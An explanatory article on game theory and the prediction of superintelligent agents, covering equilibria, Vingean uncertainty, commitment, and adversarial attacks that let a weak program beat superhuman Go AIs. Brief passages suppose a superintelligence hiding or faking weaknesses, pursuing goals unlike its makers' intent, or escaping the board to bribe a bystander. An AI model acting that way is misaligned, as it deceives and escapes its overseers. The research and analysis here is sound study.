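# Predicting superintelligent agents in strategic interactions: commitment, simple policies and program equilibrium

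## What does it mean to predict another agent in a game?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy. People dealing with one would want to predict its actions, which would often depend on what it expected them to do. Most of what anyone can say about predicting a superintelligence in such situations starts from a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of these situations. The same ideas also bear on why a very capable agent might want others to predict it.

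The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", and he named social skills along with scientific creativity and general wisdom. The social skills matter for games. Bluffing, bargaining and guessing at other minds are things in which people might hope to keep an edge over a machine, and on this definition they would have none. A superintelligence would still have limits. It could not beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, for example, because correct play on both sides always ends in a draw. (US federal agencies now use the words far more loosely. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026 they write "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence of any kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).)

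### Predicting something that can react

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about a person may well affect what it predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with the example of kicking a rock or a person down a hill. To predict what the rock will do, it is enough to know its mass, the slope and how firmly it sits in the ground. A person may dodge or hit back, depending on what he expects the kicker to do next.

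The same entry gives a harder example. A fugitive has to cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten travellers on another, and cobras kill one in five on the last. If nobody is chasing him, he needs only those figures, and he takes the safe bridge. If an armed pursuer is on the far bank, however, she will shoot him if she waits at the bridge he picks. She will expect him to take the safe bridge, so perhaps he should risk the rocks. But she can follow that reasoning as well as he can, so perhaps he should risk the cobras, but she can follow that too. Any good reason he finds for choosing a bridge is also a reason for her to wait there. She has the same problem, because he can retrace her reasoning.

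Until the 1940s, neither philosophers nor economists knew how to solve this kind of problem mathematically. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the first general theory in 1944, and John Nash extended it from 1950 on.

### Games, actions and policies

In game theory, a game is any situation in which at least one agent must anticipate how others will respond to do as well as possible. The agents are called players. Each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number that expresses how much the player wants that outcome. Payoffs cover everything a player cares about, so if Ann is fond of Bob, her payoffs already reflect that. A payoff table lists the payoffs for every combination of choices.

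An action is a single move. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it may face. In chess, advancing the king's pawn is an action, while a policy includes a reply to every position that could arise. Such a rule is usually called a policy in computer science and a strategy in game theory.

It also matters what each player knows when choosing. A game is sequential if one player sees what the other has done before choosing, and simultaneous if neither does. Players in a simultaneous game can still act at different times. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two firms settle their marketing campaigns months apart, but the game is simultaneous if neither knows the other's plan when it settles its own.

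### Three games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either takes 1 for itself or gives the other 3. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting". Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between computer programs, uses this version in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. It is easier to follow than the story that gave the game its name, in which each of two suspects can get off by confessing and implicating the other. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

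| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Bob cooperates, Ann's best response is to defect, which gives her 4 instead of 3. If Bob defects, her best response is still to defect, which gives her 1 instead of 0. One action strictly dominates another if it gives a player more whatever the others do, so for Ann, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

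Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 4 by defecting alone. A promise beforehand does not help, since nothing enforces it. Letting Bob choose after he has seen Ann's choice does not help either. If Ann has cooperated, Bob gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If she has defected, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. He defects either way, and Ann can work this out, so she defects too. Game theorists call this backward induction, because it starts from the last choice and works back to the first.

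In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each lay down a coin, heads or tails. Even wins 1 from Odd if the coins match, and Odd wins 1 from Even if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would have won by showing the other side. The solution is a mixed strategy, a policy that chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If Odd shows heads 60% of the time, Even can show heads every time and win 60% of rounds, for an average gain of 0.2 a round. Even can exploit any mix by Odd except exactly 50% heads, and Odd can do the same to Even. Both therefore show heads half the time, and each has an expected gain of 0. Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* gives the general rule that in a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between the actions that the other is mixing. Nash proved that, under certain restrictions, every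 game has at least one equilibrium of this kind (a definite choice counts as a mix with all the weight on one action).

A superintelligent Even would also average 0 against a fair coin, provided that it could neither see the coin nor tamper with it.

The fugitive at the river can use the same method. If he cares only about surviving and his pursuer cares only about killing him, then in equilibrium he chooses the safe bridge with probability 36/121, the rocks with 40/121 and the cobras with 45/121. She waits at them with probabilities 49/121, 41/121 and 31/121. He uses the most dangerous bridge most often, which he can do without lowering his chances because she is there least often. His chance of getting across is 72/121, or about 60%, wherever she waits. He could tell her his probabilities and be no worse off, as long as she did not see the result of his dice roll.

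The last of the three games is Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action dominates. Ann's best response to a driver who swerves is to go straight, for 4 instead of 3, and her best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, for 1 instead of 0. So there are two equilibria in definite choices, one in which Ann swerves and Bob does not, and one the other way round. There is a mixed equilibrium as well. If Bob goes straight with probability *p*, then Ann can expect

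- 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p* from swerving, and
- 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p* from going straight.

These are equal when *p* = ½. If both drivers go straight half the time, they crash in one meeting out of four and each averages 2, which is less than the 3 each would get if both swerved.

If Bob sees Ann's move before he chooses, backward induction gives Chicken a single solution, in which Ann goes straight, Bob swerves, and she gets 4 to his 1. Moving first where the other player can see it therefore wins Chicken, but it makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma and guarantees a loss in matching pennies. This is why the value of commitment, which means visibly binding oneself in advance, depends so much on the game.

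### How far an equilibrium is a prediction

A Nash equilibrium can serve as a forecast that stays true after the players hear it, but it doesn't always tell us what they will do. If we tell Ann and Bob that both will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither has a reason to cooperate instead. In matching pennies, the only such forecast is that each player will choose heads or tails with equal probability, which doesn't help us predict the next choice. In Chicken, there are three such forecasts and they contradict one another, so we can't predict the outcome from the payoff table alone.

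Even when a game has only one equilibrium, predicting that the players will reach it requires assumptions. Encyclopedia.com's entry lists the standard ones, including that the players are rational and that the structure of the game is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes equilibria as tools for analysis, not as predictions of what anyone should expect to observe. In experiments, people often don't play the equilibrium, and the game theorists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed a variant of equilibrium for players who allow for one another's mistakes.

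The payoffs are also an assumption, perhaps the least reliable one when the agent is an unfamiliar kind of mind. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards what one wants. Two minds with the same information tend to agree more as they get better at predicting, since there is only one reality to check against. Getting better at steering doesn't bring their goals closer together, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides of a war. If that is right, Ann can infer a good deal about how accurate an agent's beliefs are from knowing that it is superintelligent, but almost nothing about what payoffs to assign it.

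### Four things to predict

Ann might try to predict Bob's next action, the outcome of their meeting, his policy, or just one property of his policy. She could know any of these and be badly wrong about the others.

A player can predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. Someone playing against Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human, can be confident of losing without being able to name its next move. Writers on AI call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In the case of the fugitive's notice on the tree, the pursuer knows his full policy but still cannot tell which bridge he will take today. And if Bob has swerved every morning this week, Ann may be right to expect him to swerve tomorrow, while having no idea what he would do if she behaved differently.

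A property of a policy, such as "it never pays blackmailers", is narrower than the whole policy. A would-be blackmailer who is sure of this property has no reason to make a threat for money, even if he understands little else about his target.

Chicken shows why so little can be enough. Suppose Ann moves first and Bob sees whether she goes straight or swerves. He can respond to each move by going straight or swerving, so he has four possible policies.

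| Bob's policy | Ann's payoff if she goes straight | Ann's payoff if she swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 4 | 3 |
| Do the opposite of Ann | 4 | 1 |
| Always go straight | 0 | 1 |
| Do the same as Ann | 0 | 3 |

Ann should go straight if Bob would swerve on seeing her go straight, and she should swerve if he would go straight. She doesn't need to know what he would do if she swerved, unless she also wants to predict her own payoff from swerving, which could be 1 or 3. Bob's real policy might depend on the weather, the other traffic and the look on Ann's face, and have millions of cases that she could never follow, but she would still only need to know how he would respond to her going straight. In the simultaneous game, a similarly coarse prediction is enough, namely whether the chance that he goes straight is above or below one half.

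Knowing one property of another agent's policy is not always enough to choose well. Suppose Ann moves first in a Prisoner's Dilemma and is certain that Bob will cooperate if she does. If he would defect in response to defection, she should cooperate and get 3, since defecting would get her 1. If he would cooperate whatever she does, she should defect and get 4. She therefore needs to know how he would respond to each of her moves, which in this small game is his entire policy.

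Another difficulty with Bob's policy of returning like for like is that his payoffs give Ann no reason to expect him to keep to it. Once she has cooperated, he gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. In Chicken, by contrast, his payoffs give her reason to expect him to swerve if he sees her go straight, because he gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing. To rely on a policy that Bob will later be tempted to drop, Ann needs other evidence that he will keep to it, such as his source code if he is a program.

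## Can people predict an agent far more capable than themselves?

Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play those moves and be just as strong. By the same reasoning, people could not predict everything a superintelligence would do. But this doesn't rule out predicting some of its behavior, and experiments on superhuman Go and chess programs show that weaker players can sometimes learn important things about how a stronger one will behave.

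### The argument from chess

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument on Arbital, a reference website. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

1. Suppose Ann can say, for any position and before her clock runs out, which move Deep Blue would make.
2. Whenever it is her turn, she can then work out what Deep Blue would do in her place, and do that.
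3. She would therefore play as well as Deep Blue.
4. She is in fact a much weaker player, so she cannot predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states more generally that, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Vinge once tried to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the rejection letter, which began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

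The principle assumes that Ann has limited time and no machine to help her. One reader of Arbital objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations with pen and paper. That is true, but the game would be over long before Ann finished. If she had her own copy of Deep Blue, she could predict its moves in time, but she could also play as well as it does by playing those moves herself. The argument therefore still holds for Ann and her copy together.

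The argument is also only about predicting *every* move. Ann can probably predict an obvious recapture, and certainly a move when only one is legal. The argument doesn't establish how often she must be wrong, only that her mistakes must be enough to account for the difference in strength. In many games, a prediction that is usually right is nearly as useful as one that is always right.

### Why the result can be easier to predict than the moves

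Vingean uncertainty can seem contradictory because the moves in a chess game determine the result, yet Ann can be surer of the result than of the moves.

Arbital answers with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, Ann writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. If she has no idea and there are 20 legal moves, she can give each 5%. RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

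She also reacts in opposite ways when the two players surprise her. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that it found something better than anything she saw, and she expects to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she concludes that it has randomly picked a bad one, and she expects to win sooner. This is possible because Ann cannot follow all the consequences of the rules of chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that a surprising move by a stronger player is evidence about consequences the weaker player had missed.

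The supplement extends this beyond chess, arguing that the smarter an AI is, the easier it becomes to predict that it will get whatever it is steering towards. But that is only useful to someone who knows its goal. In chess everyone knows Deep Blue is trying to win, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that an AI's goals might not be the ones its makers intended. Their example is a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its makers may think it wants to solve mazes, until they let it out near some red paint and it starts painting the ground. Arbital's partial answer is that we can sometimes recognise an agent's means without knowing its ends. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, even if we had no idea what the power was for.

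Even someone who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict the outcome of a game, because the outcome can also depend on the other player. Suppose Bob, a superintelligence, is playing Chicken with Ann. His best outcome is the one in which he goes straight and she swerves. But if she goes straight, he can get at most 1, however clever he is. We can safely predict that he will do well given what she does, but not that he will get what he most wants. In chess this difference hardly matters, because Ann will lose whatever moves she makes.

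### Moves that nobody thought of

A superintelligence might find an action that is not in the payoff table. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a stronger form, in which the agent wins by using facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. For example, someone in the eleventh century would understand cooling a house by running river water over its surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to him because he would not know the physics that makes it work.

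An agent can also be uncontainable without being especially capable. It may be less capable than people overall but search among strategies that they find hard to think about. So surprising behaviour is not good evidence of superior intelligence. In the Go attacks described below, for example, the program that surprised people was a very poor Go player.

In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a careful person can contain even a perfect player. Arbital adds that this holds only if the players are limited to moves on the board. A machine that could turn some of its transistors into a radio might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. It would then be playing in the real world, which is far more complicated. A prediction from a payoff table therefore depends on the table listing every option, and the more capable the agent, the less confident we can be that it does.

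### What the argument leaves open

The chess argument works only where knowing the stronger player's move would help the weaker player play better. In a small solved game, that knowledge would not help, because the weaker player already knows the best move.

The same is true of dominated actions in much larger games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann can predict that Bob will defect, however clever he is, if she has his payoffs right and his choice has no influence on hers. She doesn't need to be as clever as Bob to predict this, because she is only predicting that he will avoid a mistake she can see herself.

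Ann can also predict a property of a policy even if she can't predict each action. A chess novice who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still be sure that it won't give away its queen for nothing. If it seems to, the novice can be fairly sure that it is getting something in return.

A superintelligence also could not predict some things much better than people can. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson give the example of chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. More intelligence would extend this limit a little but could not remove it, since no measurement is perfectly precise. Heninger and Johnson think some important parts of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for the same reason, which would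 make people harder to manipulate. One commenter replied that an agent can often manage without predicting a chaotic system. People cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and a good pinball player keeps the ball out of the parts of the table where he would lose control of it.

### Could any simple method predict an intelligent agent?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more ambitious claim than Vinge's principle. They suspect that intelligence and predictability trade off against each other, so an agent that a much simpler system can easily predict is not very intelligent. They call this a paradox for AI safety, because making an AI safe requires being able to predict whether its behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes.

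They assume that no agent can know for certain what it will decide until it has finished deliberating, that is, weighing the reasons for and against an action. Suppose someone had a fairly simple procedure for predicting with certainty whether a particular AI would do harm. If the AI was intelligent enough, it could run this procedure on itself. It would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption, so no such procedure can exist.

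They concede that this does not rule out probable predictions. People often predict their own decisions, and in one of their examples a person is fairly confident, without much thought, of not having ice cream for dinner. But they doubt that such predictions will be good enough for AI safety. When the stakes are very high, they want a proven margin of error, and they know of no method that provides one. They also cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must contain a model of that system. They take this to mean that the controller would have to be about as complex as the AI, and so just as hard to predict.

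For most games the concession matters more than the argument. In simultaneous Chicken, Ann needs only to forecast one thing about Bob, not to control him, and a very crude model of him may be enough for that. The argument also doesn't apply to questions that an agent has already settled. If Bob has finished deliberating and bound himself to a policy, Ann has no deliberation left to predict.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves criticize an earlier argument of this kind. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no single algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program is safe to run. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, either, but engineers still make reliable calculators because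 they only have to understand the one they are building.

### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. Their program won nearly all of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could easily beat it.

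The team trained the attacking program by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the program looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacking program lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

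So they trained a second version against the repaired KataGo. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This attacker won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo without look-ahead. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo took 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo took ten million steps, which can need more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

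Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attacker's strategy by studying its games and then used it without help from a computer. On a public Go server, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. He also used the strategy to beat Leela Zero, another leading program, and other people later used it against several more.

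Someone who knew only how strong KataGo was would have wrongly predicted that it would beat an opponent that loses to amateurs. So Vingean confidence about outcomes can fail when an agent is superhuman on average but has a blind spot. Pelrine could not have predicted most of KataGo's moves, but to beat it he only needed to know that its policy would not defend a ring of stones in time.

To gain this knowledge, however, Wang and colleagues had to practise on a copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats. People dealing with a superintelligence might have no copy of it, and it would probably not fall for the same trick many times. Unlike a Go program, it might also conceal a weakness, or pretend to have one so that people rely on it.

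### Attempts to remove the weakness

Even a novice can learn to defend against the ring attack once someone has explained it. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was already under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

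*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. One of the new defences trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker learned to beat KataGo, and then KataGo learned to beat the attacker. The table shows how well newly trained attackers did against the defended programs.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's look-ahead steps per move | Attacker's wins |
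|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with both of these attacks added, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |

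The "gift" attack was new. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented it from taking a stone back. Every other attack in the table was a variant of the ring. The variants look similar to a person and are about equally easy for a person to stop, but a KataGo that had learned to stop one could still lose to another.

The remaining defence was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with another type, a vision transformer. The new program played at a professional level, but ring attacks beat it too, so the original type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself. Such a program may never face an opponent that exposes its mistake.

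Capability still made a difference in these experiments. The attackers won less often when KataGo looked further ahead, and each win against the defended versions took more effort. KataGo's weaknesses also changed as it improved. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on its strongest network worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier and weaker one. Someone who had studied only the early version would have learned little about how to beat the later ones.

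### Learning to predict AlphaZero

While the Go attackers looked for a stronger player's mistakes, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people what a stronger player does well (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They studied AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

The researchers first looked for patterns in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network that could explain why it preferred one sequence of moves to another. They kept the patterns that contained something absent from human games and that another AI could learn and use. They turned each remaining pattern, which they called a concept, into a set of chess puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and keep attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead made a quiet queen move to regroup its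 pieces on the other side.

Four top grandmasters tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more puzzles. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, so they could learn to predict some decisions of a player much stronger than themselves. This is what we should expect from the chess argument, which links predicting a player to matching its strength. The grandmasters also learned to play these positions better as they learned to predict AlphaZero's moves in them.

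But four people is a small sample, and these four were among the best players in the world. Schut and colleagues had also filtered out concepts that were hard to teach, so we can't infer from the results how much of AlphaZero's play is beyond human understanding. And AlphaZero was not playing against the grandmasters while they studied it. A player might have reason to change its play if its opponent were learning to predict it.

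### What would knowing a superintelligence's strategy be worth?

The economist Mehmet Ismail argues that a superhuman machine could not remain superhuman if people knew its whole strategy. In *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he gives four assumptions and argues that any three of them can be true together, but not all four. The journal *Mathematical Social Sciences* published the result, according to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024).

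| Assumption | What it means | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman machine | The machine outperforms the human in some game, the human never outperforms it, and it can always get at least the average human payoff | The human outperforms the machine in some games |
| Access to the machine's strategy | The human knows the machine's strategy throughout the game | The human responds to a mistaken guess about the strategy |
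| Rationality | The human gives a best response to that strategy | The human knows the strategy but plays badly |
| Strategic unpredictability | The human can always depart from what the machine predicts | The machine foresees the human's choice and responds to it |

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. If the first player stops at once, she gets 2 and the second player gets 1. If the second player stops at the next turn, he gets 4 and she gets 1. Stopping at the third turn gives her 4 and him 3, stopping at the fourth gives her 3 and him 6, and so on. The total grows with each turn, but the player who stops gets more than the other player, and 1 more than he or she would get by continuing if the other player stopped at the next turn.

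Backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once. In experiments people usually continue, and a review found that the average stopping point in games of this type was never earlier than 40% of the way through. A machine that stopped at once would get less than the human average, so it would not be superhuman. A superhuman machine must therefore sometimes continue. But the human knows the machine's strategy, and Ismail argues that she can use that knowledge to get more than the machine, whichever of them goes first. That contradicts the assumption that she never outperforms it.

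Ismail miscalculates the human average in a game of *m* turns as above 0.8*m* − 0.5, and concludes that six turns are enough for the proof. Players who stop 40% of the way through get about 0.4*m* + 0.5 on average, so the proof needs more than ten turns.

The last step is a more serious problem, because Ann's best response does not always give her more than the machine gets. Suppose the game has 20 turns. The machine always continues at its first seven turns, and at each of its last three it stops with probability 60%. Ann knows this, but she can't tell when it will stop. If she continues when the machine might stop next, she has a 60% chance of losing 1 and a 40% chance that she can gain 2. On average she gains 0.2, so she continues each time. Her average payoff is about 16.3 whether she goes first or second. The machine averages about 17.1 if it goes first and 19.1 if it goes second.

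Ann could guarantee that she finishes ahead by stopping earlier and taking 16, but this would lower her average payoff by about 0.3. Ismail defines outperforming by whether a player has *some* strategy that would put her ahead, so the contradiction still follows from his definition. But a rational Ann would not use that strategy. She would know the machine's full policy, respond optimally, and still get less than the machine.

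## When does a rational agent gain by being predictable, and when does it lose?

Being predictable helps an agent when other players respond to its expected behavior in ways that benefit it, and hurts when they can exploit that behavior. In Chicken, Ann gets 4 by visibly committing to go straight, compared with an average of 2 in the mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, she would lose every round if she showed her coin before the other player chose.

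### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory of such commitments in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory. He hadn't read the book itself.

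His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller doesn't believe him, since he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. Once the seller sees the contract, she can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

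The buyer gains by giving up an option that the seller would have used against him. The bet has to be irreversible, though, and Schelling noticed a way around it. The seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave that person with nothing. Bets with many people would be harder to undo. (If the seller has meanwhile bound herself to $19,000, there is no sale at all.)

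Cleverness can be a disadvantage in this kind of bargaining. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who is. A superintelligence might have the same trouble if others expected it to find a way out of any position it took. Schelling also thought that people can commit more convincingly to a principle or a round number than to a wage like $2.07½, which is one reason to choose simple policies.

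### Threats and promises

When Ann commits to going straight, she fixes a single action. A threat or a promise is a commitment to a policy, because it fixes how a player will respond to what the other player does.

If Ann moves first in Chicken, Bob normally swerves and gets 1. But if he has visibly bound himself beforehand to go straight if she does, going straight would get her 0, so she swerves, he goes straight, and he gets 4. Carrying out this threat would leave Bob worse off, since he would get 0 by crashing and 1 by swerving. He binds himself only because he expects the threat to make Ann swerve, and she is more likely to swerve the surer she is that he would carry it out.

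In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob moves second and gains from being able to bind himself. If he promises to cooperate in return for Ann's cooperation, she cooperates and he gets 3 instead of 1, even though the promise stops him from taking 4 when his turn comes. He doesn't need to add a threat, because defecting is already in his interest if Ann defects. In other games a player might need both a promise and a threat, and Schelling gives an example.

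Schelling illustrates promises with a corporation's legal right to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. Often nothing like this is available to make a promise binding. A kidnapper may want to release his victim, and the victim may gladly swear silence, but neither can find a way to guarantee it. Schelling suggests that the victim could commit some shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him into silence.

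Dividing a deal into small steps can also help. If two people agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars each, either may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a reason to keep the other's trust.

### How much can a leader gain?

Schelling taught through examples rather than general theorems, as the economist Roger Myerson (2009) observes. But the gain from commitment also has a simple mathematical form. Call the player who visibly commits first the leader, and the player who then gives a best response the follower. If the leader commits to a policy *x*, which may be a mixture, and the follower responds with *y*, the most the leader can get is

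*V* = the maximum of *u*(*x*, *y*), over all pairs in which *y* is a best response to *x*,

where *u* is the leader's payoff. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, who studied how to compute this maximum, illustrated it in 2006 with the following game. Ann is the leader, and her payoff comes first.

| | Bob chooses Left | Bob chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Ann chooses Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

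Top gives Ann 1 more than Bottom whatever Bob does, so Bottom is strictly dominated. If they choose simultaneously, she therefore chooses Top, Bob chooses Left, and she gets 2. She gains by visibly committing to Bottom, because Bob then chooses Right and she gets 3.

She can do better still by committing to a fair coin toss between Top and Bottom. Bob then expects ½ from either column, and if he breaks the tie by choosing Right, Ann averages 3.5. If she doesn't want to depend on his goodwill, she can choose Bottom 51% of the time. Right is then strictly better for him, and she averages 3.49. But Bob must know the odds and not the outcome. If he saw how a fair coin landed, he would choose Left whenever it came up Top, and she would average only 2.5.

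In a two-player game, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy never has to do worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because she can commit to her part of the equilibrium and the follower's part is then a best response. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where an outside device gives each player private advice that neither gains by disobeying. In Chicken, for example, a traffic light could choose one driver at random, with equal chances, to go straight and tell the other to swerve. Each driver would then average 2.5, which is more than in the mixed equilibrium but well below the leader's 4.

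When the device advises Bob to choose an action, that action is his best response to the odds he then assigns to Ann's actions. Ann's average payoff is an average over the pieces of advice Bob might receive, so her expected payoff after at least one of them must be at least that high. She can commit to the odds that go with that piece of advice, and Bob will respond as advised. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* gives another proof using linear programming.

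The theorem assumes that the follower knows the leader's odds and responds optimally. In some games the leader cannot break the follower's indifference by adjusting her odds. She then has a range of possible equilibrium payoffs, so von Stengel and Zamir compare whole ranges. The leader may also gain nothing, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where her payoff is still 1.

### How others come to see a disposition

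Bob's promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma is useless if Ann can't tell that he has bound himself. He might have a contract to show her, but people also rely on one another without contracts. Several writers have asked whether people can do this by judging each other's character.

The philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of people. Straightforward maximizers defect whenever doing so benefits them, while constrained maximizers cooperate with anyone they take to be another constrained maximizer. If everyone's character were transparent, constrained maximizers would get 3 from each other in our Prisoner's Dilemma, and straightforward maximizers would never get more than 1. If nobody could tell the two kinds apart, straightforward maximizers would do better. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their character with some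 accuracy but not with certainty.

How accurate do these judgements have to be? Suppose two constrained maximizers recognise each other with probability *p*, and a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one with probability *q*. Otherwise both players defect and get 1. Compared with that, recognition gains a constrained maximizer 2 and being fooled costs her 1, while fooling someone gains a straightforward maximizer 3. If half the population is of each kind, constrained maximizers do better on average when

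½ × 2*p* − ½ × *q* > ½ × 3*q*, or *p* > 2*q*.

Constrained maximizers must recognise each other more than twice as often as the others fool them. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, they must recognise each other more than six times as often as they are fooled (*p* > 6*q*), because most of the people they meet are trying to fool them.

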